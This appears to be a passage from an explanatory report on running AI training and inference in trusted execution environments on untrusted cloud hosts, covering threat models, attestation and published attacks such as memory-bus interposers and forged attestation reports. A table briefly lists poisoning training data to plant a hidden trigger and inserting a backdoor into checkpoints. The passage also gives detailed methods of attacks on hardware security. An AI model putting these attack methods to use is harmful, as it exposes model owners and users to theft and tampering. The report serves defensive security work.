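# AI training and inference on an untrusted host and hypervisor

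## What a host machine controls and what a trusted execution environment takes away from it

Confidential computing is a way to run a program on someone else's machine so that the machine's administrators cannot read the program's data or secretly change its results. It is particularly useful to AI developers because large models need servers that few organisations own, so model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data and users' questions often end up on a cloud provider's hardware. The usual tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the processor hardware isolates the program from the software that manages the machine. A TEE is useful because administrators otherwise have almost complete control over the program and its data.

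### Server, firmware, hypervisor and guest

A typical AI server holds one or two central processors (CPUs), their memory, disks, network cards and up to eight graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. When the power comes on, firmware, the code stored on the board and its components, sets up the memory and devices and starts the host's operating system. A small management controller stays on throughout and lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely. The hypervisor, part of the host's software, divides the server into virtual machines. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer, and the customer's AI job runs inside one.

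An ordinary hypervisor can read a guest's memory without exploiting a security flaw, because virtualisation gives it that access. A program in the guest uses virtual addresses. The guest's operating system translates these into what it treats as physical addresses, and the processor then uses tables written by the hypervisor to translate those into real locations in the memory chips. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore find any part of the guest's memory and read or overwrite the weights, prompts or instructions stored there. They can also read or overwrite the guest's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, because control passes to the hypervisor each time the guest pauses for an interrupt or a device request.

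The host can also tamper with the guest at startup, because it loads the guest's firmware, kernel and kernel settings and could load doctored versions of any of them, as Reshetova and Bilbao point out in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) study the security of NVIDIA's protected GPU mode in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They note that without this mode, host administrators can freely read and modify the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU.

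### Four properties that come apart

What the customer wants from such a machine falls under four headings, and a design can provide some of them without the rest.

- Confidentiality: nobody outside the guest can read its data. The host cannot copy a model's weights out of memory.
- Integrity: nobody outside can alter data or code unnoticed. The host cannot turn a lending model's "refuse" into "approve".
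- Freshness: data read back is the latest version written. A training run that saved its progress this morning does not resume from last week's file.
- Availability: the service runs when its users need it. A chatbot keeps answering.

Memory encryption mostly protects confidentiality. In the white paper on its current TEE, AMD (2020) describes a replay attack, in which an attacker who cannot decrypt a page copies its encrypted bytes, waits, and writes the old copy back over the new contents. The guest then decrypts a value that was once genuine, and its software generally cannot detect the change.

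None of the designs discussed here guarantees availability, and this is partly deliberate. A cloud operator has to be able to take its machine back, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control or end a guest without the guest's consent. A malicious hypervisor can use the same power to keep the guest from ever running.

### The confidential VM

In a confidential VM, a TEE protects the guest's memory and registers from the host. The major cloud providers offer two designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

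AMD developed its design in stages, starting in 2016 with SEV, which encrypted each guest's memory under a key that software cannot read. A year later, SEV-ES added encryption of the guest's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. AMD designed both for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might have exploitable bugs but nobody was using it to attack the guest. SEV-SNP drops that assumption and adds hardware control of page ownership, so that only a page's owner can write to it. It is designed so that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error, which provides both integrity and freshness for memory.

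TDX provides similar protection in a different way. Intel supplies a signed piece of software, the TDX module, which runs between the hypervisor and the guest in a processor mode the hypervisor can't access. The hypervisor calls the module to create, schedule or delete a guest. When a guest pauses, the module saves the guest's registers in protected memory and clears them before returning control to the hypervisor. The processor also encrypts the guest's memory and attaches a check value to each line of it. A failed check terminates the guest.

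Under either design, the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time and starts and stops guests, but it can no longer access their contents.

A guest must still share some memory with the host to reach a disk or a network. It marks each page as private or shared with a bit in its own page tables. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page warns that the hypervisor fully controls the contents of shared pages and that sensitive data must never be placed in them.

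These protections would not help if the host could start a modified guest, or present an ordinary guest as a confidential one. Both designs therefore include attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software and configuration the guest started with. A key server can check this report before releasing the keys to the guest's disk.

The customer must still trust the hardware and software that have to work correctly for the security claims to hold, known as the trusted computing base. For SEV-SNP, this consists of AMD's chip, the secure processor on it (a separate controller that manages the TEE) and the guest's own software. For TDX, it includes Intel's processor, the TDX module, a few other signed Intel components and the guest's own software. Neither includes the host's firmware, operating system, hypervisor, devices or administrators. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek,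 Copik and colleagues (2025) criticize TDX for including the whole guest operating system in the trusted computing base. With Intel's older SGX, which protects a single program, the base needs only a thin software layer instead, but they found SGX harder to use for complex jobs.

A CPU-only TEE would not protect the GPU, where most AI computation happens. A network card or disk can carry data that stays encrypted, but a GPU has to compute on plaintext in its own memory. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, which began with the Hopper generation (the H100), extends the TEE to the GPU. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, blocks the host from that region, and exchanges encrypted data with the guest. This requires the guest to be a confidential VM on the CPU. The guest holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who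 breaks into the guest also defeats the GPU's protection, as Gu and colleagues stress.

Homomorphic encryption, a cryptographic alternative to TEEs, computes on data without decrypting it. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which makes it impractical for large language models. They found that the H100's confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%, and by less as batches and inputs grew. Running the Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs, they measured losses under 10% on one processor socket, though TDX lost 12–24% when the job was spread over two. But TEEs provide weaker assurance. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, observe that a TEE's security depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously, unlike that of the cryptographic methods.

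### One request and one training step

Suppose a doctor sends a question about a patient to a language model running in a confidential VM with one H100. The host handles the request at every stage, though not always in a form it can read.

1. Network. The question arrives encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. The host's network card and hypervisor pass the packets into a shared page of guest memory. Administrators can delay, drop or count packets. They cannot read the text, provided the encryption ends inside the guest. If a load balancer outside the guest decrypts the traffic, whoever runs the load balancer can read the question.
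2. Guest memory. The guest copies the message into private memory, decrypts it and converts it into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model works on. The hypervisor decides when the guest runs and which physical pages it occupies, but cannot get plaintext out of them.
3. Staging buffer. The GPU has no access to the guest's private memory. The driver software inside the guest encrypts the tokens under a key agreed with the GPU and places them in a staging buffer, which is shared memory. The host can copy, overwrite or replace what lies there.
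4. PCIe link. The GPU fetches the encrypted data across the link, where anyone controlling the host may record or modify the traffic.
5. GPU memory. The GPU checks and decrypts the data inside its protected region, where the weights already sit in plaintext, and runs the model. The host cannot read the region. It can still detach the GPU or assign it to another guest.
6. Reply. The output returns through the staging buffer to the guest, which encrypts it for the doctor and gives it to the host's network to deliver, or not.

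There is less evidence for the third and fourth stages than for the others. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, is closed source, so Gu and colleagues inferred how it handles user data from the encryption keys it fetches. On the paths they could inspect, the GPU and its drivers encrypted most payloads but left some control information unencrypted. The staging buffer may eventually become unnecessary, because with a newer scheme, Trusted I/O, a GPU that has passed attestation could read the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted link. In early 2026, Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, still depended on the buffer, and Linux had only just gained initial support for PCIe link encryption.

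A training step follows the same route but moves more data through more stages. The guest first reads a batch of examples from a disk or a storage server. The host runs that disk, and neither SEV-SNP nor TDX encrypts what the guest stores on it. AMD recommends full-disk encryption, which the customer has to set up inside the guest. The batch then passes through the staging buffer and over the PCIe link to the GPU. The GPU runs the model on the batch, measures the error, computes the corrections to the weights (the gradients) and applies them.

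When a model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs it runs on also have to exchange data at every step. Inside a server, this traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential VM, but it encrypts only the PCIe traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for performance, so anyone who can tap those connections could read or alter the data. NVIDIA's 2026 hardware is meant to close this gap. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes a single security domain covering the 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and interconnects of a Vera Rubin rack. Gradients that travel between servers cross the host's network, so they also need encryption.

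The guest periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, to disk, where the host may hold the encrypted file for weeks. The host cannot read the file, but it can delete it or return an older one that still decrypts under the same key. AMD's rule that a guest reads what it last wrote covers private memory but not files. Training is more exposed than inference here because a stale checkpoint or a repeated batch affects the weights and every answer the model later gives, while tampering with an inference request spoils only one answer.

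### Who the host may be, and who relies on the protection

An untrusted host may be controlled by an intruder, an insider or the operator itself, and each has different capabilities. An intruder gains root (full administrative control) through a software bug, a stolen password or an escape from a neighbouring guest, and usually works remotely and has to hide from the operator. An insider, such as a cloud administrator, starts with valid credentials and perhaps a key to the machine room. The operator has the strongest position because it controls every layer of software on every server, possesses the hardware and can take as long as it likes. A design that stops an intruder may well fail against an operator with physical access to the hardware.

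Reshetova and Bilbao justify treating the host as hostile by the amount of software it runs, any part of which might contain a flaw. The assumption does not imply that the operator is malicious. An honest operator also benefits, because a break-in to its hypervisor no longer exposes every customer's data.

Intel uses the term "relying party" for someone who relies on the protection, either the owner of a workload or a user of the service it provides. AI workloads have more relying parties than these two, and they want different things.

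The owner of the weights fears theft. Chrapek and colleagues cite costs that can reach tens of millions of dollars for training and fine-tuning alone, and a thief can avoid them by copying the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announcement gives the security of model weights as a main reason for the company's research in this area. A data owner, such as a hospital that supplies records for fine-tuning, wants to keep the records secret from the cloud provider and often from the model's developer as well. A user wants the prompt to stay private and the answer to come from the advertised model. An outside verifier, such as an auditor or regulator, may own nothing on the machine and want only evidence of what ran there, for example that a developer trained on the data it declared.

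A TEE protects the guest from the host but does not protect a user from the guest, so these parties do not benefit equally. If the guest's software logs every prompt and sends the log to the developer, the hardware protects that software like any other. The user's only safeguard is attestation, which helps only if someone has examined the program that the report identifies. The verifier's position is even harder when a developer runs its own data centre, because the host and guest then have the same owner and the verifier has to treat both as possible adversaries.

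## Setting out the adversary's powers and what is left out of scope

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker can do, what a design must still protect, and which attacks the design is not meant to stop. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a system is secure.

### A server that carries every message

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a hostile host. The system consists of clients, a server, and a protected program that runs in a TEE on that server. The program follows its code, and the server can neither read nor change the program's memory. The server controls everything else, including the operating system, the stored files and every message that enters or leaves the program. It can intercept, modify, reorder, discard or replay those messages.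 It can also stop and restart the program at any time, or run several copies at once.

Encryption does not remove all of these powers. A secure channel between a client and the program stops the server from reading or altering a message, but the server can still discard it. Storage is harder to protect because the program loses its protected memory when it stops, so after a restart it depends on state that the server has stored. Brandenburger and colleagues use the term rollback attack for a server returning an outdated copy of that state. In a forking attack, the server runs several copies of the program and connects different clients to different copies.

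Two of their assumptions do not carry over to AI work. They assume that clients trust one another, but a hospital and a model developer may not. They also assume that the protected program is correct, which nobody can safely assume of a full operating system running an inference server.

### The Linux kernel's threat matrix

The guest's operating system needs particular attention because its programmers traditionally trusted the machine underneath it. Reshetova and Bilbao describe the host as a more powerful kind of external attacker, one that sits on the same machine and controls most of the kernel's communication with hardware. They sort its attacks into four rows:

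- Malicious configuration: the host changes the guest's firmware, bootloader, kernel, kernel modules or command line.
- Data attacks: the host reads, alters or replays data on its way between the guest and a disk, network card or other device that the host manages.
- Malformed input: the host sends the kernel something broken, such as a device message with an impossible length. A driver that fails to check it may let the host take over the kernel. Reshetova and Bilbao also put side channels in this row.
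- Malicious input: the host sends a valid message with a harmful value. A false time could make the guest accept an expired certificate, and predictable "random" numbers could make its keys guessable. Even the moment at which an interrupt arrives can be an attack.

The difference between the last two rows matters for testing. Engineers can look for malformed-input bugs by feeding a driver invalid data and watching for crashes, but this won't reveal a false time, which passes every format check. The guest needs either a second source for the time or a way to do without it.

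The matrix has no row for an adversary who restarts a guest or runs duplicates of it, which Brandenburger and colleagues cover. They leave out malformed input, which the matrix includes, because they assume the protected program has no bugs. A specification for AI training and inference needs to include the attacks from both sources.

### Host powers against AI assets

The kernel document protects two assets, the kernel's running state and its private memory. An AI customer cares about other things. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, describe ITX, an experimental TEE inside an AI accelerator made by the company Graphcore. They name the initial weights, input data, checkpoints and outputs as what it must protect. Adding prompts and gradients, and supposing for the moment that neither a TEE nor encryption stands in the way, the host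 could do the following harm:

| Asset | Read | Modify | Replay or reorder | Discard | Restart or duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A competitor gets the model without paying to train it. | A medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. | The server loads last month's model, with a flaw the developer has since fixed. | A safety filter's weights never load, and requests go through unfiltered. | The operator runs ten copies of a model licensed for one. |
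| Prompts | An administrator reads a patient's symptoms. | The model answers a question the doctor did not ask. | An AI agent receives a payment instruction twice and pays twice. | A fraud detector never sees the suspicious transfer. | The host reruns one prompt many times and measures each run to infer its contents. |
| Outputs | A rival learns the price in a draft bid. | A clean scan result replaces a finding of cancer. | A trader receives yesterday's forecast as today's. | A warning about a failing pump never arrives. | The operator reruns a request until it likes the answer, and delivers only that one. |
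| Training data | Hospital records leak. | Poisoned examples teach the model a hidden trigger. | Repeated batches give one source too much influence. | One group's records vanish, and the model serves that group badly. | Two runs use different data, and an auditor sees only one. |
| Gradients | An attacker reconstructs training examples from them. | Altered corrections steer the model towards an attacker's goal. | An old correction pushes the weights the wrong way. | One hospital's contribution never reaches the shared model. | A duplicated worker counts its examples twice. |
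| Checkpoints | A thief gets a nearly finished model. | A backdoor enters halfway through training. | Training resumes from before a safety correction. | After a crash, weeks of computing are lost. | The operator continues a second, undeclared run from the same point. |

Lyngaas (2026) reported on research in which tampering of this kind with the hardware under major AI models made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers (*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, CNN).

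Authenticated encryption, which hides data and attaches a check value that exposes any change, protects against most reading and modification by the host. It does much less against the host's other powers, such as replaying old data, because an old checkpoint or a repeated prompt still carries a valid check value. To detect either, the guest needs a record of what should come next, and the host must not be able to reset that record.

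A threat model also has to define success, and Vaswani and colleagues define it strictly. The final trained model must be identical, bit for bit, to the one the job would have produced without an attacker, and each inference request must return the result it would have returned without one. A repeated batch or a missing record therefore counts as an integrity failure even if no byte of the data has changed. The bitwise standard suits Graphcore's chip because its compiler fixes the schedule of the whole computation in advance. Large GPU jobs often give slightly different results from run to run, so a specification for them might instead require that the job used exactly the declared code and inputs, each the declared number of times.

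### What four published models trust

Published threat models agree that the host's software may be hostile, but they differ in what they trust instead. The kernel document and ITX come from engineers describing their own systems, while Gu and colleagues reconstruct the threat model of NVIDIA's protected GPU mode from outside the company. NVIDIA's own *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a deployment guide, lists seven parties to a deployment and what the others may trust each of them to do.

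| Threat model | Attacker | What the customer must trust | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshetova and Bilbao | Host and hypervisor, plus the kernel's traditional attackers | The TEE's hardware and its security manager | Denial of service |
| NVIDIA | Anyone with privileged access to host, storage, network or data centre | Guest image, inference code and key-release service; the operator for availability | Denial of service, side channels, physical attack |
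| Gu and colleagues | Host software, people with physical access, and anyone controlling the CPU–GPU link | The confidential VM, the CPU and the GPU | Denial of service, sophisticated physical attack |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Host software, people with physical access, and the factory | Accelerator, its security chip, the compiler and some board connections | Denial of service, most side channels |

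The two accounts of NVIDIA's technology differ on physical access. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker may be physically present and able to access the host's memory. They exclude only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, because the dense packaging makes these difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes all physical attacks, and a buyer should rely only on this narrower claim of protection. Gu and colleagues also include powers that a CPU-only threat model would miss, such as the host replacing the GPU's firmware or changing its settings through the server's management controller.

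NVIDIA's guide is most useful on distrust between customers. It warns that confidential computing does not protect a data owner from a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider, from vulnerable inference code or from an application that logs its inputs. It also does not help if someone corrupts the administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Any specification should mention this last risk, because whoever can rewrite the key-release policy can have the weights delivered to a guest of their choice. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and that code handling customers' data may also need source review or an outside audit.

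ITX removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator checks and decrypts the code and data, so a training job can run on a server whose CPU has no TEE. Vaswani and colleagues also assume that attackers control manufacturing once the chip's design is final. But the customer must trust the compiler to translate the model correctly. Parties who distrust one another can each review the training script, compile it themselves and confirm that they all get the same program. The first version also relies on a control chip on the board and on unencrypted links between accelerators, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access could attack both.

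### Denial of service

All four models exclude denial of service for much the same reason. Reshetova and Bilbao explain that the host owns the processor time, memory and network bandwidth that the guest uses, and can withdraw them at any time. NVIDIA points out that the operator can power the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the guest. In slides on attestation, AMD describes the cloud provider as trusted for availability, meaning that it is trusted to keep running the guest, which no encryption scheme can force it to do.

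Excluding denial of service is reasonable when a job visibly stops, but a designer can easily apply the exclusion too broadly. Suppose several hospitals train a model together and the host drops one hospital's gradients. If the run still finishes, the customer receives a wrong model, which is worse than none. A specification should therefore allow the host to halt a job, but should not allow a job to finish with missing inputs undetected.

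Some AI systems also depend on availability for their safety. If one model screens the requests sent to another, and the host can stop the screening model while the other keeps answering, then a denial-of-service attack removes the safeguard even though such attacks are out of scope. The designer can avoid this by making the answering model reject any request that arrives without the screening model's approval.

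### Side channels

In its white paper, AMD gives two reasons for leaving many side channels out of SEV-SNP's threat model. First, programmers can already write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, to resist these attacks, so AMD leaves that work to them. Second, AMD puts protecting a guest's data ahead of preventing fingerprinting, in which the host uses the guest's memory accesses and performance counters to work out what program it is running. AMD argues that the data in a database, for example, is usually more sensitive than the version of the database software.

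AMD applied this position in May 2026, after researchers showed how a malicious hypervisor could spy on guests through features meant for sharing cache and memory bandwidth fairly. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) classed all the techniques as out of scope and recommended constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secrets they handle. Intel responded similarly to TDXRay, research on tracing a TDX guest's memory accesses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) announcement leaves the problem to software inside the TEE, which can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance.

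Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues report in *Confidential Computing* that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, treats side channels as out of scope, as the chip makers do, because preventing them depends on other vendors and application developers as well as on the TEE's manufacturer. But they add that the guarantees of confidential computing assume that no exploitable side channel exists. If one does, the host may learn what the encryption was supposed to hide.

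Other authors treat side channels differently. Reshetova and Bilbao count them as part of the guest kernel's attack surface, which makes sense because chip makers have left side-channel defences to the developers they are writing for. Vaswani and colleagues exclude timing, power use and traffic analysis, but want ITX to resist attacks based on memory access patterns.

AMD's reasoning applies less well to AI than to cryptography. A language model looks up a table entry for every token, so ordinary inference code makes memory accesses that depend on the prompt. Rewriting an inference system to avoid such accesses is a far bigger task than rewriting an encryption routine, and few customers could check that someone had done it properly. AMD has also begun to address some leaks in hardware. In its *SNPeek* bulletin, AMD again calls a set of side channels out of scope, but it points to two protections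 introduced with its Zen 5 processors, one that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor and one that covers performance counters. A specification should therefore list the channels that matter and who must close each one.

### Physical access to memory

The sharpest dispute concerns interposers. AMD's 2020 white paper excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because they were very complex and needed considerable local access and resources. Intel (2025) explains that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data, and that it published these limits in 2021. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for two interposer attacks on SGX. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm takes the same position on physical attacks.

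Researchers reply that this leaves out the people whom customers bought the technology to guard against. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, who built an interposer that makes a server's memory writes disappear, stress that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list three ways an attacker might get to the hardware:

- Insiders: a technician, administrator or contractor already has access to the racks.
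- Supply chain: someone plants an interposer or swaps a memory module while the server is in transit or being set up.
- Compelled access: the authorities order the operator to let them in.

The attacker needs only one brief visit and then works entirely in software. The parts cost $159, excluding research and assembly, but the team has published its designs, so a later attacker could skip much of the research. AMD's argument from complexity is much weaker than it was in 2020. Intel describes its encryption accurately, but in doing so concedes the researchers' main point, that an operator with access to the memory can defeat the protection.

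The boundary is also less clear than the manufacturers suggest. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, reads encrypted traffic on the memory bus without changing it. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD declined to provide a fix and referred to the threat table in its white paper. That table lists two physical attacks, analysing memory chips offline and corrupting memory while the guest runs, and TEE.fail is neither. According to Bertani and colleagues, the Confidential Computing Consortium counts bus monitoring among the basic physical attacks that are in scope, so a customer could reasonably have expected protection. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, showed that their attack also breaks GPU attestation, which depends on the confidential VM.

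Whether a flaw is in scope affects what a customer can expect after its discovery. For the flaw in the *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* bulletin, AMD issued a CVE, new firmware, and version values that customers can look for in an attestation report. It offered nothing for the attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which needs access to the motherboard. AMD sometimes fixes out-of-scope flaws anyway, but customers cannot count on this. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw that also needs physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra layer of defence.

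Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. A platform's owner can use certificates to show during attestation which machines it controls. This helps a hospital that trusts a cloud company's guards and locked rooms but not all of its software. It does little for an auditor checking a developer's own data centre, because the certificate would only confirm that the party under suspicion holds the hardware. The threat model for such an audit has to include physical access, and the auditor will need evidence that the developer could not have produced alone, such as tamper-evident seals and independent inspection of the servers.

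## Verifying what was started before releasing weights or data

Because the host loads the guest's software, it can start a different guest from the one the customer was promised. Attestation lets the customer check which guest the host started before handing over the key to encrypted weights or data.

### From launch to key release

Suppose a developer wants to serve its model from a rented machine. It stores the encrypted weights on the host's disk and keeps the key on a key server it controls. Six steps lead from the guest's launch to the release of the key, and each blocks something the host could otherwise do.

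1. Launch measurement. As the host puts the guest's first memory pages in place, AMD's secure processor or Intel's TDX module hashes them. The host can still load a doctored kernel, provided it accepts that the hash will change. Where the measurement directly covers only the guest's firmware, that firmware has to hash the kernel and command line in turn.
2. Fresh challenge. The key server sends the guest a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and expects it back inside the report. A host that saved a valid report last month cannot pass it off as new.
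3. Signed report. The guest asks the hardware for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own to go into it, usually a hash of the nonce and of a public key that the guest has just generated. The hardware adds the launch measurement, firmware versions and security settings, and signs the result. The host does not have the signing key, so it can neither write a report nor edit one.
4. Certificate chain. The key server follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate. This exposes a host that imitates a TEE in ordinary software and signs with a key of its own.
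5. Comparison with reference values. A valid signature shows only that some guest started on a genuine chip. The key server compares the measurement with the value the developer calculated from its own build, and checks that debug mode, which would let the host read the guest's memory, is off. A host that runs the wrong software in a real TEE fails here.
6. Key release. The key server encrypts the weights' key to the public key in the report. The host carries this message to the guest but cannot open it.

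France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises tying the decryption of sensitive data cryptographically to attestation, so that a host that skips attestation is left with encrypted weights and no key. A host could ignore a check that only raised a warning.

The usual way of handing out keys in a data centre, which the vendor Confidential AI describes in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, offers no such protection. A program running under Kubernetes, the standard software for managing applications across many servers, presents an identity to a secrets broker. The broker trusts Kubernetes' control software to have assigned that identity correctly, so an operator who runs the control software could give any program any identity.

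### What the measurement leaves out

Attestation verifies a workload's initial state (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy et al., 2025), but an AI server then loads much of what its users care about, including the weights, data, configuration and often the inference program.

The security company Trail of Bits found several such gaps in WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta uses to run AI features such as message summaries on SEV-SNP guests and NVIDIA GPUs. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the guest read environment variables from a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used a variable to make the guest load malicious code, and attestation would still have succeeded. In another, the measurement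 left out the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the guest's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them to gain access to the guest's private memory. Meta now filters the variables and uses a bootloader that verifies the tables.

WhatsApp's client also relied on the firmware version stated in the report, although compromised firmware can state a false one. It now reads the version from AMD's certificate for the signing key. The report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one guest once could have copied its report and TLS keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

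A developer can extend the measurement to cover the weights in two ways. The simpler is to put the hash of the weights file into the guest's image and have the loader reject any other file, but every update then needs a new image and a new reference value. Alternatively, the image can contain a public key and accept any weights with a valid signature, which makes updates easy but lets the host supply an older signed version. TDX also provides registers to which the running guest can add hashes of what it loads, and later reports include these. A hash only identifies a file, so attesting how the model behaves or what data went into it takes other methods.

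The launch measurement does not change if an intruder takes over the guest after launch. Outsiders can connect the measurement to reviewed source code only if they can rebuild the image from that source and get the same hash. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards this but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

### The GPU's own attestation

The guest's measurement does not cover the GPU, whose firmware the host may have replaced. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore produce their own reports, and Gu and colleagues traced how the H100 does this.

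During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses this key to sign its attestation reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, which links every report to one physical GPU.

A verifier program inside the guest then makes these checks:

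- It collects five certificates leading from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root with a copy of its own, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
- It asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The host can block this traffic, so a careful verifier treats a missing answer as a failure.
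- It requests the report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block identifying the driver and firmware versions.
- It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

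If everything matches, the user can choose to put the GPU into its ready state, but a design should not leave this to the user. The guest's image should contain the verifier and send weights only to a GPU that has passed, because a remote customer can then confirm from the guest's measurement that the image does both. The customer still has to trust NVIDIA's firmware, most of which is closed source, because a match shows only that the GPU runs what NVIDIA released.

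### Binding the CPU and GPU reports together

Intel or AMD signs the attestation for the guest, NVIDIA signs the one for the GPU, and separate services often verify them. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by CENSUS, evaluated TDX guests with H100s on Google Cloud using Intel's Trust Authority alongside NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.

Two valid reports prove that a genuine guest and a genuine GPU exist somewhere, but not that they are connected. Putting the same nonce in both reports shows only that both are recent, since a dishonest host can forward one nonce to two machines. In a stronger design, the guest attests the GPU over the same session whose keys will protect the weights, then includes a hash of the GPU's report in the 64 bytes of data it adds to its own report. The customer receives one signed statement that a known program checked this particular GPU. However, this design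 depends on the CPU's report, which researchers have shown can be forged.

### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack disclosed in October 2025, steals the key that Intel's attestation reports rely on. It uses an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

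The attack works because Intel's server memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can recognise a repeated value at an address even though they cannot decrypt it. To make a signature, the attested program fills a small table with precomputed numbers and looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each table entry and matched later reads against it, which revealed the secret a few bits at a time. One signing operation was enough to extract an attestation key. Their interposer monitored only one memory channel, but they also controlled the host's software, so they could choose where data sat in memory and when the program ran.

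SGX and TDX both depend on a single Intel-signed program that certifies attestation keys on each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted that program's key, used it to certify attestation keys they had made, and could then sign reports for TDX guests that did not exist. The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on the latest patches would have accepted the forgeries. The researchers demonstrated the attack on fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips.

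The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5 processors, the researchers got around the feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because an interposer reads the bus directly. They extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a guest, even though its code was constant-time, the defence AMD recommends against side channels. That key belonged to the guest's software, and the researchers did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

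The researchers got around NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU's fused key. They attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX guests. Using a forged TDX report, they presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A language-model front end and a notebook server then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A key server relying on those reports would have sent the key to the weights to an ordinary machine whose owner could read everything.

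One stolen key can also expose more than one machine. In Secret, a blockchain system whose nodes all share a master key, the researchers extracted a single node's private key and used it to obtain the master key. Model weights have the same weakness because every server holds the same copy. User prompts can avoid it if each guest has its own keys.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that can forge attestation reports on Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The attack exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the secure processor, then uses weak access controls on the chip's fuses to read the seed of its attestation key. AMD derives that key from chip secrets and the firmware version, so anyone with the seed can also compute the key for a patched version. On a chip whose seed has been stolen, even the certificate check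 that Meta added would not reveal the old firmware. De Meulemeester and colleagues also forged reports on TDX, using their write-dropping interposer.

### Diversion and relay of attested connections

An attacker can also mislead the customer about where a connection ends, even when every attestation report is genuine. This is a danger in attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to a TLS connection so that, for example, a phone app can check a guest before sending it a prompt. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two formal analyses of attested TLS in 2026. They cover different attacks, diversion and relay, but SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflates the two.

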